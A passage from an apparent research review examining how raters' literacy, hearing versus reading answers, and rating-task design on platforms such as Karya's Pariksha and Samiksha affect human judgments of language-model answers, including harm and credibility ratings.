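Here p is the probability that the rater chooses the answer without the mistake, L is 1 for slow readers and 0 for fluent ones, and H is 1 when the rater hears the answers and 0 when they read them. The important number is d, which shows whether hearing helps slow readers more than fluent ones. Suppose fluent readers choose the sound answer 80% of the time in either format, and slow readers do so 60% of the time when they read. The possible results for slow readers who listen would then mean different things:

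- If they also reach 80%, reading was the obstacle.
- If they stay at 60% and miss the same mistakes as before, the obstacle is probably vocabulary, background knowledge or the task itself.
- If they stay at 60% but now miss mistakes near the beginning where they used to miss those near the end, listening has replaced a reading problem with a memory problem.

Detecting the first of these results with 80% power would take about 28 people in each group. If hearing raised slow readers only to 70%, it would take about 120. These are minimums, because people will differ in how much hearing helps them. Testing whether the benefit depends on speaking or tapping would take about four times as many people for a difference of the same size.

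The ten pairs without mistakes would show whether slow readers have a stronger length bias or prefer simpler wording. The researchers should recruit two separate panels per condition to rate these pairs. Comparing the two panels within each condition would show how much disagreement to expect from noise alone.

Researchers can't assign literacy at random, so slow and fluent readers will differ in other ways that adjustment can't fully remove. They can avoid this problem by studying people who read one language but only speak another. Someone in Benin who went to school in French may read French fluently and Fongbe hardly at all. If the same person judges the same answers in both languages, by reading and by listening, schooling, income, age and memory stay constant while reading skill varies. Researchers would need human translators and speakers for the Fongbe versions, since a poor translation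 or an unnatural voice would spoil the comparison.

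## Judging harm and trustworthiness

A rater who misses the mistake about cooked rice will also miss that the answer is dangerous. But accurate answers can also be harmful if they are cruel or help someone hurt other people. No published experiment appears to have compared harm judgments from people who read a model's answers with those from people who listened to the same answers.

The projects best placed to collect such judgments avoided doing so. Broukhim and colleagues left out distressing recordings, as well as PRISM's themed conversations because those were meant to be controversial. For ethical reasons, Pariksha, a 2024 project that collected ratings of model answers in Indian languages, used no human raters to judge safety.

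*TTA-Bench* (2025) tests models that turn written descriptions into audio. Participants labelled 3,000 generated clips as toxic, non-toxic or uncertain. The guidelines listed sounds that suggest a dangerous scene, such as screams, gunshots and sirens. A sound like a scream has no written version, so labels for such clips can't be used to compare how people judge harm in audio and in text.

The closest evidence therefore comes from other tasks, in which people labelled recorded speech, considered moral dilemmas or judged search results.

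### Toxic words and toxic voices

"It would be a shame if something happened to your family" could be sympathy or a threat. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) uses this sentence to explain to annotators why toxicity in speech depends on more than the words. The dataset has 20,000 short clips in English, 20,000 in Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Annotators listened to each clip and said whether it was toxic. If it was, they said whether the cause was particular words or the clip's effect on the listener, for example through a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a veiled threat.

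Annotators called 16% of the English clips and 19% of the Spanish clips toxic. Nobody labelled the same clips from transcripts alone, so MuTox can't show how often hearing a clip changes a person's verdict. However, the researchers also trained classifiers to predict the annotators' labels, some from the audio and others from automatic transcripts. The table shows how often each classifier scores a toxic clip higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

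| Test clips | Classifier given the audio | Classifier given a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Average across languages | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The classifier with the audio did no better on average and clearly worse in English and Spanish, which suggests that tone wasn't the main reason people called clips toxic. But tone could still matter more than this result implies. The audio classifier used an encoder that also handles text, and it may have kept the meaning of the words while losing much of the tone. Costa-jussà and colleagues also found likely toxic clips by running a text classifier on transcripts, so a clip with harmless words and a menacing voice could get into the dataset only among the clips chosen as clean. They acknowledge that this may have biased the dataset towards toxic wording.

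Toxic wording was also far more common than toxic tone in *ToxicTone* (2025), a dataset of Mandarin recordings. Its 11 annotators could give more than one reason for calling a clip toxic. They chose specific words almost 8,000 times and a threatening tone about 560 times. A safety check that used only transcripts could catch most toxic clips in such a dataset and still miss most threats that depend on the voice.

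Listening can also correct mistakes in a transcript. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reports that when a group annotated MuTox further, many clips that had seemed ambiguous became clearer once the group considered the audio. The researchers advise annotators to rely mainly on the audio because speech recognizers often make errors when filling gaps in unclear speech. Some clips may therefore have become clearer because people could hear the right words rather than the tone.

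Of these studies, only *The perception and evaluation of written and spoken hate speech in German* had the same people judge the same sentences in both formats. Eighteen native speakers read and heard sentences taken from real hate speech. They rated each one by clicking inside a square, with one axis for how acceptable the sentence was and the other for how strongly it warranted consequences. Sentences about the Holocaust and ironic sentences were at the extremes in both formats. This suggests that hearing a sentence rather than reading it doesn't overturn judgments about the clearest cases, but 18 people are too few to rule out smaller changes.

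How much tone matters depends on how the speech is produced. Text-to-speech software that reads a written answer in a neutral voice adds little menace and may even soften an insult. But a model that generates its own speech can sound contemptuous or seductive while using ordinary words, and a rater who reads only the transcript can't judge that tone.

Some developers of voice moderation tools nevertheless take their training labels from text. The system in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024) transcribes each recording, and a text classifier assigns the toxicity label. Human annotators label only the recordings used for validation and testing, which costs less and exposes fewer people to abuse. The resulting model takes audio as input, but its training labels miss threats conveyed only by the voice.

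Long spoken answers may also be hard to judge for harm. In MuTox, Costa-jussà and colleagues used only clips of 2 to 8 seconds, because annotators had found shorter ones hard to understand and the researchers thought longer ones could contain too much to take in and label. The average PRISM answer takes about 34 seconds to hear, so a rater may have trouble remembering one harmful sentence from the middle, especially if they also have to say which kind of harm it was.

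### Believing a wrong answer

Some answers are harmful because people believe them. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz tested whether people find information more credible when they hear it than when they read it. They recruited 399 people for one experiment and 398 for a repeat, all living in Germany and fluent in German. Half of each group read answers from a supposed search engine, and the rest heard the same answers from a supposed smart speaker. Each person received six answers. Three were wrong, including one that recommended feeding a wolf if you meet one. Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was from 1 to 7.

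| Average credibility | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all answers | 5.44 | 5.66 |
| First experiment, wrong answers | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Second experiment, all answers | 5.54 | 5.75 |
| Second experiment, wrong answers | 5.24 | 5.56 |

In both experiments, wrong answers scored 0.32 points higher when people heard them rather than read them. For accurate answers, the difference estimated by regression was only about 0.1 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. So listening made people less sensitive to mistakes more than it raised their ratings overall. Because the result held in a preregistered replication, it is one of the more reliable findings on listening.

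The effect is small compared with how much people trusted the wrong answers in either format. Even readers gave them more than 5 out of 7. If raters judged model answers in the same way, switching from audio to text would help a little, but they would still miss many mistakes.

The experiments also changed the supposed source along with the format. Readers thought the text came from a search engine, while listeners thought the voice came from a smart speaker. People may be used to doubting search results, or may associate smart speakers with simple, reliable facts. The recordings all used Amazon's Alexa, and another voice might have been less convincing. A test with AI-generated answers should tell both groups that the same chatbot produced them.

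It is unclear whether listeners care less than readers about where information comes from. In the first experiment, written answers were rated more credible when they named a reputable source than when they named none (5.65 versus 5.37), but naming a source made no difference to spoken answers (5.80 versus 5.79). The second experiment did not repeat this result, as leaving out the source made almost no difference in either format.

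Utz offers two explanations for why people find speech more credible than text. People tend to assume in conversation that what they hear is true, and they can reread text to look for inconsistencies. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but research on trick questions suggests that memory isn't the whole reason.

In *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, Geipel and Keysar asked 89 people 30 short trivia questions, half written and half spoken. Ten questions contained an error, such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", which should have named Noah. The researchers warned participants that some questions might be wrong and told them how to say so. Participants caught 53% of the errors when reading and 43% when listening. On questions without errors, they were right 81% of the time when reading and 80% when listening.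 If they had misheard or forgotten the spoken questions, they should have done worse on the ones without errors too.

The difference appeared only among people who heard the spoken questions before they read the written ones. Those who read first did about equally well in both formats. Geipel and Keysar suggest that reading put them in a more analytical frame of mind, which lasted while they listened. A rating project could easily test this by showing a few written examples to literate raters before the audio begins.

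The researchers found a similar difference with riddles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you pass the person in second place in a race, you are now second, not first. Among 353 people, those who read the riddles got 35% right and those who heard them got 25%. On two easier riddles without a tempting wrong answer, both groups got nearly 90% right. An experiment in Beijing with 389 people and riddles in Chinese gave a similar result, although some listeners had trouble with the sound.

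Suppose one of two answers contains a serious mistake, and raters who notice it always prefer the other answer, while raters who miss it choose at random. With the detection rates from the trivia questions, which differ by ten points, 76.5% of readers and 71.5% of listeners would choose the sound answer. The difference is modest because about half of all raters would miss the mistake in either format.

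Almost all the answers that Cho and colleagues tested were correct, so the experiments by Gaiser and Utz give a better idea of what happens when a model is wrong.

Speech may also change how people see the system and weigh risks. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) found, in an online experiment with 2,165 Americans, that participants attributed more human qualities to a simulated language model when it answered in speech and text than in text alone. In a University of Chicago study with three experiments on new technologies, people thought the benefits outweighed the risks by a wider margin when they heard about a technology than when they read about it. If the same applies to model answers, listeners might be more lenient towards advice that is useful but risky, such as how to treat an injury at home. Neither study asked people to judge how harmful an answer was.

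### Moral dilemmas

Some harm judgments depend on values more than facts. Raters may disagree about whether an answer should ever recommend hurting one person to save several, even if they all understand it. Brouwer (2020), in *The interplay between emotion and modality in the Foreign-Language effect*, tested whether hearing a dilemma rather than reading it changes such judgments. She gave six moral dilemmas to 154 Dutch speakers who knew English well. In one, a train will kill five people unless you push a man onto the tracks, which kills him. Each person heard three dilemmas and read three, either all in Dutch or all in English, and pressed a button to say whether the proposed action was appropriate.

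Brouwer tried to make reading more like listening by showing only a sentence or two at a time. People approved of the action 55% of the time when they listened and 34% when they read. She suggests that clicking through the text took mental effort that people would otherwise have used to weigh the action's good and bad effects, but notes that other researchers have found listening more demanding than reading.

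The results for individual dilemmas make a simple shift in values less likely. Among people who answered in Dutch, approval of the six actions ranged from 8% to 74% when they read, but only from 34% to 63% when they listened. Approval of keeping the money in a lost wallet rose from 8% to 56%, while approval of diverting the train with a switch, so that it kills one person instead of five, fell from 74% to 45%. Listeners' answers were closer to an even split, as they would be if some people had lost track of the story and guessed. Guessing is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because so many people would have had to guess. But since it may explain some of it, these six dilemmas are not enough to conclude that listening makes people more willing to sacrifice one person for many.

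In *The moral foreign language effect is stable across presentation modalities*, Muda, Pieńkosz and colleagues found no effect of hearing dilemmas rather than reading them. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 165 Polish speakers to read or hear three dilemmas, in Polish or English. Participants rated the proposed actions from 1 to 7, and the average ratings of readers and listeners were almost identical (p = 0.98). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if format made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence against an effect.

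Muda and colleagues also combined and reanalysed two experiments from a 2019 study by Brouwer, each with only 60 participants. They found no clear evidence that the effect of using a foreign language on people's choices differed between reading and listening (p = 0.107), and Brouwer's larger experiment didn't find a difference either. The 2019 study had seemed to show an effect only when people listened, but its readers could go back over the dilemmas on paper, whereas its listeners heard them once.

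The language itself may still matter. In Brouwer's larger experiment, people approved of the more personal and violent actions 52% of the time in English and 37% in Dutch, with little difference for the other actions, but Muda and colleagues found no consistent effect of language. A project that collects harm judgments in English from people who speak another language at home should therefore compare some of those judgments with ones made in the rater's first language, whether the answers are written or spoken.

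### When other people can hear

All participants in these experiments gave their verdicts by clicking, typing or pressing a button. A rater who replies by voice in a shared home also has to consider who is listening. They may not want their family to hear them say that an answer about contraception is acceptable, or that an insult to another religion isn't offensive. Even playing the answer through a speaker could embarrass them. This could shift the label in either direction, depending on what the rater thinks the listeners would approve of.

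Audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) lets people answer survey questions privately and without having to read. They hear recorded questions through headphones and answer by pressing a key or touching the screen. The interviewer doesn't hear the questions or see the answers.

*Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence* (Turner et al., 1998) reports a US experiment that randomly assigned about 1,700 boys and young men to answer by ACASI or on a paper form. With ACASI, 5.5% reported having had sex with another male, compared with 1.5% on paper. Reports of injecting drugs were also at least three times as common with ACASI. Both methods kept the answers from the interviewer, so that kind of privacy can't explain the difference. Participants may have worried that someone would later see the paper, or some may have had trouble reading it.

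Results from poorer countries are less clear. *Sexual Behavior and STI/HIV Status Among Adolescents in Rural Malawi* (Mensch, Hewett and colleagues, 2008) compared ACASI with face-to-face interviews among unmarried women aged 15 to 21. More women reported several partners with ACASI, but more reported ever having had sex when an interviewer asked them. With both methods, some women who said they had never had sex tested positive for a sexually transmitted infection. Using an unfamiliar computer doesn't necessarily make people more honest, and they may trust a good interviewer more.

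These studies asked people about their own behaviour, which is usually more sensitive than their opinion of a chatbot's answer. The benefit is therefore probably smaller for harm judgments, except where the opinion itself could get the rater into trouble. Headphones and two large coloured buttons would still be an inexpensive precaution, because someone watching would see the rater tap a colour without knowing the question.

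A project could test whether the precaution matters by randomly assigning raters to speak or tap their verdicts on the same answers, with everyone using headphones. The answers should cover both sensitive and ordinary subjects. If speaking changes verdicts on contraception but not on cooked rice, the setting is a more likely cause than speech itself.

### How stable are written harm judgments?

A change in judgment between reading and listening means little if people would also change their minds when reading the same thing twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in two datasets of written material, PRISM and PluriHarms. PluriHarms raters score how harmful a prompt is, not a model's answer to it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

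The researchers used software to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes, a survey-research term for answers people give when they have no real opinion. They attributed another 32% to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

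But PRISM participants usually saw several models' replies together, and a greeting may deserve a lower score beside a better one. Some of the changes could therefore reflect this comparison rather than the lack of an opinion.

The 36% for PluriHarms also exaggerates the problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meaningfully more harmful than the other, so raters should have scored them differently. The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give a fairer picture:

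| Difference between one person's two scores | Share of 281 comparisons |
|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 70.8% |
| 16 to 30 points | 12.5% |
| More than 30 points | 16.7% |

If the prompts really were equivalent, wording alone therefore caused a difference of more than 30 points in about one comparison in six. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a reaction to surface wording. The person may also have misunderstood the second request, which sounds like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know what the shutdown system is for. Weaker readers might have this problem more often, and hearing the request wouldn't solve it.

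Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining panel was stricter, because the less consistent half of the raters had given harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65.

The correlation does not show that the stricter labels are right. Someone who finds nearly everything extremely harmful will look consistent because the scale ends at 100. If their scores average 95, no more than a third of them can be 85 or lower, which leaves little room for gaps of 15 points. A more discriminating rater who uses the whole scale has many more chances to be inconsistent. This limit, rather than leniency among careless raters, may explain part of the correlation.

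Some verdicts would also change if the researchers removed the same number of raters at random. Suppose 55% of all possible raters consider a prompt harmful. A panel of five will have a majority for "harmful" 59% of the time, so two such panels will agree only 52% of the time. If 80% consider it harmful, two panels will agree 89% of the time. The 18.6% is therefore best read as a sign of how many verdicts depend on who is on the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way improves reward models.

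They also found that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so inattention alone couldn't explain the results. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained little of the difference between raters. A project therefore can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting a particular kind of person, and it would need to repeat some items to find out how stable its labels are.

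Ghafouri and colleagues chose their dataset because the same person had scored similar items more than once, which is rare. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in a rater's state may shape their labels. It also points out that datasets don't reliably include rater IDs. Without them, nobody can tell whether two conflicting labels came from the same person.

Researchers comparing reading and listening can have each rater judge some answers twice in the same format and others once in each format. If 17% of repeated written judgments move by more than 30 points, and 20% do when the rater switches to audio, listening has added very little change, but if the second figure is 40%, it has added a lot. Researchers who collected only the switched judgments couldn't tell how much of the change came from listening.

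Readers and listeners may mean different things by "harmful", and repeating items won't reveal this. A listener who always counts a contemptuous voice as harmful will be as consistent as a reader who considers only the words. The instructions for existing audio datasets differ on whether to count the voice. MuTox asked annotators to count an aggressive tone, while *TTA-Bench* told its raters to judge only the content and ignore how clear or fluent the audio was. Raters of spoken answers need to know whether the voice counts, and a project could ask about the words and the voice separately.

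## How speech-first platforms collect ratings

Almost everyone in the experiments described so far could read well. Speech-first platforms rely on voice recording and audio guidance to collect data, and they try to recruit people whom sites such as Prolific don't reach. Karya, a nonprofit in Bengaluru, India, supplied the raters for two large studies of model answers, Pariksha and Samiksha. In both, raters read the answers and spoke only to explain their judgments.

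### How Karya works

Karya grew out of a Microsoft Research project and became independent in 2021. It pays people in India, most of them on low incomes, to produce and check data for technology companies, universities and governments. According to Karya's *End of The Year 2025*, its workforce grew from just over 50,000 to about 130,000 during 2025. By July 2026, Karya reported more than 200,000 workers, datasets in over 115 languages and $4.42 million in wages paid directly to workers since it began.

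That is about $22 per worker. The workers Karya profiles have earned between $333 and $3,000, so a small group probably does much of the work. If so, a description of the average worker may not fit the people who rate models.

TIME reported in 2023 that when Karya first opened its app to anyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. Karya then turned to local nonprofits, which gave access codes to the people who most needed the money. *ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the routine in a project that collected 1,060 traditional recipes in ten endangered languages of eastern India.

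1. With help from local nonprofits, Karya hires one coordinator per language, who lives in the area and speaks the language.
2. The coordinator recruits 30 to 50 people, and Karya demonstrates the app in person.
3. Workers follow icons and recorded instructions in their own language. The app saves their work on the phone and uploads it when there is a connection.
4. The coordinator reviews each submission and may ask for a new recording. Project managers then check a sample across languages.
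5. After approval, Karya pays the worker through the app. Each recipe earned $8.68.

The icons date from an early version of the app, which Abraham, Goel and colleagues tested with 36 Marathi speakers (*Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers*, 2020). Twelve lived in a village with no mobile signal, twelve lived in a city slum and twelve were university students. None of the villagers or slum residents owned a smartphone. The recording screen had three hand-drawn buttons showing a person speaking into a phone, a person listening, and a hand pointing to the next sentence. The last two stayed grey until the worker made a recording, so it was clear which button to press first.

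In 2023, TIME reported that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, plus a 50% bonus once someone had confirmed that the recordings were accurate. Rating seems to have paid less. Pariksha's raters earned 10 rupees per item, each of which took about five minutes. That comes to 120 rupees (roughly $1.40) an hour, still several times the minimum wage.

### Recording takes less reading than rating

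An app that works without much text doesn't make every task on it possible without reading.

| Task | What the worker has to read |
|---|---|
| Explaining a recipe aloud | Almost nothing, if icons and recordings give the instructions |
| Recording set sentences | One sentence at a time |
| Scoring a written answer | The prompt, an answer of up to 300 or 400 words, and the rating options |
| Comparing two written answers | The prompt, both answers and the options |

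Even Karya's recording projects have mostly involved people who can read. The villagers in the Marathi study were all fluent readers and averaged ten years of schooling. The slum residents averaged eight years, though at least one had only two. They all had to read sentences aloud, many from children's stories. Joshi and colleagues designed their app to accommodate people who can't read, but their coordinators looked for women who could read and write their language fluently.

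Karya describes its average worker as a woman in her early twenties who stayed at school until Class 11 or 12, the last two years of secondary education in India. She has less schooling than most of the people who rated answers for OpenAI, but she can probably read a chatbot's reply.

Karya also trains workers to move from simple tasks to better-paid ones, so its raters may read better than its average worker. One rater it profiles, a chemistry student, learned to research unfamiliar topics and compare several sources while evaluating chatbots, which someone who joined to record speech might not be able to do.

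Recordings are also easier to check than ratings, because a reviewer can compare a recording with the sentence the worker was supposed to read. Abraham and colleagues did this with software they had adapted to Marathi using some of the recordings. It matched 82% of the villagers' recordings to the text, 77% of the slum residents' and 71% of the students'. This is good evidence that people with little money and no experience of smartphones can produce useful speech data. It doesn't show how well they would judge a model's answers, because a rating has no correct text to compare it with.

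### Pariksha

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. For each language, native speakers wrote five prompts about health, five about money and ten about local culture. In one Kannada prompt, they asked why film actors had become prominent in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. Between 12 and 20 models answered the prompts in each language, and the researchers paired each answer with every other answer to the same prompt.

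Raters saw the prompt and both answers on a smartphone, without the models' names. They tapped to choose the better answer or to mark the two as equal. They then recorded a 20- to 35-second explanation of why they had chosen one answer and rejected the other. In a separate task, raters scored single answers for language, adherence to the prompt, and made-up information. Three people judged each item.

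| | Items | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choices | 21,690 | 65,070 |
| Scores for single answers | 8,640 | 25,920 |
| Total | 30,330 | 90,990 |

All these judgments are based on 200 prompts and 2,880 answers. They rank the models precisely on those prompts but are a weaker guide to how the models would do on others.

Watts and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Kappa was 0.54 for paired choices and 0.49 for scores. If raters chose each answer 40% of the time and called a tie 20% of the time, two raters would agree on 36% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.54 would mean that they agreed on about 71%.

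That figure probably overstates how much raters would agree about two good answers. Many of the choices were easy because some of the older models did badly in every language and some answers were gibberish. Agreement was also lower on prompts about culture (0.50) than on the others (0.57), perhaps because those prompts leave more room for opinion.

Pariksha repeated a tenth of its pairs with the answers in reverse order, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Readers in the PRISM experiment, by contrast, slightly favoured the second answer. Pariksha's raters had both answers in front of them and could look back, and a small order effect would not have changed their verdicts on the easy pairs.

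Longer answers won slightly more often than shorter ones. The advantage grew with the difference in length, then shrank once the difference passed 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the much longer answers contained gibberish. Better models may also write more, so the preference for longer answers isn't necessarily length bias. Different users may also want different lengths. An Indian health organization told the Samiksha team that community health workers prefer short answers, while patients and carers prefer longer, more reassuring ones.

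Pariksha's instructions discouraged ties. Raters had to pick the better of two good answers and could call a tie only if necessary, for example when both answers were garbage. A tie is therefore more likely to mean that both answers were bad than that both were good. Raters still picked a winner in 53% of the pairs in which both answers contained made-up information, which the instructions allowed. A reward model trained on those choices would learn which wrong answer people preferred, but not that both were wrong.

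Three raters per language also gave feedback on the work. Most found paired choices easier than scoring because they didn't have to examine every aspect of an answer. Some found the concept of hallucination, or made-up information, hard to grasp, and checking for it meant searching online. This is direct evidence from model outputs that paired choices are easier, but it doesn't show whether people with little schooling benefit most, because Watts and colleagues recorded nothing about the raters except their native language.

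### Samiksha's pilot

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of Samiksha that covered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers first asked five Indian civil-society organizations what people want to know about their health. Karya workers then wrote their own questions, such as whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever, and three models answered them.

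Twenty-three raters judged the answers one at a time. They said "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to questions about clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a voice note to explain each rating. They also compared answers in pairs and explained those choices aloud.

The raters found the voice notes difficult and slow. If each note was as long as Pariksha's explanations, the four notes added 80 to 140 seconds to the reading time for each answer.

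A lack of schooling is unlikely to be the main reason. Hamna and colleagues report education only for the 15 people who wrote the questions. One had a high-school education, ten were at undergraduate level and four were at graduate level. Twelve of the 15 also worked as raters, so at least 11 of the 23 raters had gone beyond high school. Putting a judgment into words four times in a row may be tiring for anyone. The pilot can't show whether raters with less schooling would find it even harder or would be more comfortable explaining themselves aloud than in writing.

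### From accuracy to trust

*Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, with about 150,000 human judgments. The researchers had changed several parts of the rating task because of the pilot.

| | Pilot | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 3 | 11, including Indian English |
| Subjects | Health | Health, law, education and money |
| Models that people rated | 3 | 14 |
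| Question about truth | Does the information seem trustworthy and factually correct? | Would you trust the answer? |
| Content and language | "Yes", "somewhat" or "no" | Tick any faults in a list |
| Voice notes when scoring one answer | 4 | 1, about local and cultural knowledge |

The question about accuracy was dropped because non-expert raters struggled to tell whether an answer was correct. In the new version, raters could say they would trust the answer completely, trust it after checking it themselves, or want an expert to check it.

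People can answer that question honestly without knowing the facts, but it measures their trust in the answer rather than its accuracy. People can trust a confident mistake, as in the experiments by Gaiser and Utz. Literacy may also affect who chooses the middle option, which suggests searching online or asking someone. A person who can't search online may be quicker to call for an expert, so two raters who thought equally well of an answer could give it different scores.

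The list of faults replaced questions that drew the top rating in most cases and revealed little about what was wrong with the other answers. The change probably also reverses the effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree. A rater prone to it would have raised scores in the pilot by saying "yes" to "Is the language clear?", but would lower them in the larger study by ticking faults such as "The answer is repetitive or is too long". The option for an answer with no faults also came last in each list, where people who read quickly are most likely to miss it. Scores from the two studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

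Each answer received 1 to 3 points on each of four criteria, which were content, language, trust and local knowledge, and its overall score was the average of the four. For content and language, an answer with no faults got 3, an answer with one fault got 2, and an answer with more got 1. Every fault counted equally, whether it was a misspelling or a sentence that nobody could understand.

Raters who felt unable to judge local knowledge could choose a separate option, which the researchers coded as −1. The researchers don't say whether they left these ratings out of the average. If they included them, an answer with full marks for everything else would have scored 2 instead of 3.

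### Why GPT-5 came both last and second

OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked last of the 14 models when people scored answers one at a time, but second, close behind Google's Gemma-3-27B, when they compared answers in pairs. GPT-5 ranked first in Kannada and Telugu in the paired comparisons, but did not reach the top five in any language in the single-answer scoring.

In single scores, GPT-5 was 0.25 points behind the leader, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Each score is an average over four questions, so GPT-5 lost one more point in total on a typical answer. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because raters scored roughly 1,000 or more answers from each model.

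The list of faults may explain much of the difference. In a sample of answers, Bhat and colleagues found that GPT-5 tended to be wordy, use jargon and abbreviations, and give advice that didn't fit the person's situation. One worker, whose employer had never put a salary in writing, felt unable to quit, but GPT-5's advice included resigning and asking for a final settlement. A long answer gives a rater more faults to tick, but in a comparison the same rater can still find it more useful than the other answer.

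Trust and local knowledge also made up half of the single score, whereas raters who compared two answers could weigh these qualities as they liked. To find out which explanation matters more, researchers could ask the same people to judge the same answers twice, once with the list of faults and once with a simple score out of three.

The ties are just as puzzling. Raters called both answers bad in 23.8% of comparisons and both good in only 0.6%. Yet answers rated on their own averaged 2.57 out of 3, which suggests that most had only a fault or two. If raters were told to choose a winner when both answers were good, as Pariksha's were, that would explain why so few pairs counted as "both good", but not why nearly a quarter counted as "both bad". Perhaps an answer that seems acceptable by itself looks worse beside another that shows what is missing.

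Changing the form of the rating question can move a model from last place to second, even when everything is written and the raters come from the same platform. Researchers who study literacy or listening and also change the rating question could easily mistake the effect of the question for an effect of literacy or listening.

### What the two projects can't show about literacy

Pariksha and Samiksha reached people whom earlier rating projects had left out, including people in rural areas. That is valuable, but it isn't evidence about literacy, because neither project tested how well its raters read. Pariksha collected no information on schooling, and the larger Samiksha study reports neither the schooling nor the number of its raters.

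The papers also don't describe any way for raters to listen to the answers. Several parts of the task would have made little sense to a listener. For example, Samiksha asked raters about spelling mistakes, and its Tamil raters objected to an answer that mixed Tamil and Latin letters. Some raters may have used their phone's text-to-speech or asked a relative to read to them, but nobody recorded whether they did.

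The results therefore can't show whether weaker readers judge answers differently, whether hearing the answers would help them, or what people who can't read would prefer. They also can't show whether GPT-5's jargon bothered weaker readers more than stronger ones.

Collecting some of the missing information would take little effort. The app could ask each rater about their schooling and give them a two-minute reading test. It could also offer a button that plays the answers aloud, switch it on for a random half of the items, and record who uses it.

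The spoken explanations could reveal more, but neither project reports findings from them. If Pariksha's raters followed their instructions, they recorded 360 to 630 hours of explanations for their paired choices. Bhat and colleagues examined 4,749 Samiksha ratings to see why people disagreed, but they describe working from the scores and the answers.

One person could listen to 1,000 of Pariksha's recordings in about eight hours, avoiding the transcription errors that speech recognition would add. The listener could note whether each rater mentioned the answer's content or only its length, layout or tone, and whether raters who chose an answer with a serious mistake had noticed the mistake. These notes would be the first direct evidence on whether people who struggle with an answer judge it by such surface features, although they would still need to be matched with a reading test.

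Raters explained each choice after making it, but they knew beforehand that they would have to, which may have influenced what they chose. Someone who slightly preferred one answer might have picked the other because its advantages were easier to put into words. Asking for explanations on a random half of the items would show whether this happens.

### Help and pressure

New raters need help, and the people who help them can influence their judgments. In Samiksha's pilot, coordinators gave question writers examples of the questions they wanted. One example was about snake bites, and several people then wrote about rat bites. Another asked why pregnant women should avoid mango and jackfruit, and someone then wrote a question about papaya.

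The coordinators also gave raters examples of good spoken explanations, but no rules about which answers were good. If the speaker in an example praises an answer for its clear headings, raters may start to look for headings. Hamna and colleagues plan to make their examples for question writers more general. Examples for raters could come from an unrelated task, such as choosing between two photographs.

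Payment can add to the pressure. In the recipe project, workers were paid after a coordinator approved the recipe. If a project paid for ratings the same way, raters would have a reason to guess what the coordinator thought. The coordinator could instead check only that the recording is audible and gives a reason, without seeing which answer the rater chose.

Raters may also influence each other. Abraham and colleagues saw friends and relatives in the village and the slum sit together, help one another and take turns recording the same sentence. Karya profiles a couple who spend their evenings working on its projects together. Working together does no harm when people record their own voices, and it helped older participants gain confidence.

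With ratings, however, if two people discuss an answer first, researchers may count one opinion twice. Suppose independent raters would agree on 70% of items, but one pair in ten talks first and always agrees. Agreement would then rise to 73%, making the raters look more reliable than they are. Sending each item to people in different villages would prevent most of this double counting.

People may also want to please the researcher. Dell and colleagues studied this in 450 interviews in Bengaluru (*Yours Is Better!*, 2012). They showed people two versions of a piece of technology and let them believe that the interviewer had developed one. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's version, even when the two were identical. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were five times as likely. They favoured the interviewer's version even when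 the researchers had made it obviously worse.

If everyone names a favourite, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 means that about 71% choose the interviewer's version. A reward model using the formula that links rewards to choices would learn a gap of about 0.9 between two identical answers. Dell's participants weren't judging model outputs, and they answered face to face. A rater alone with a phone probably feels less pressure, but may still feel some if they know that a coordinator will listen to their explanation.

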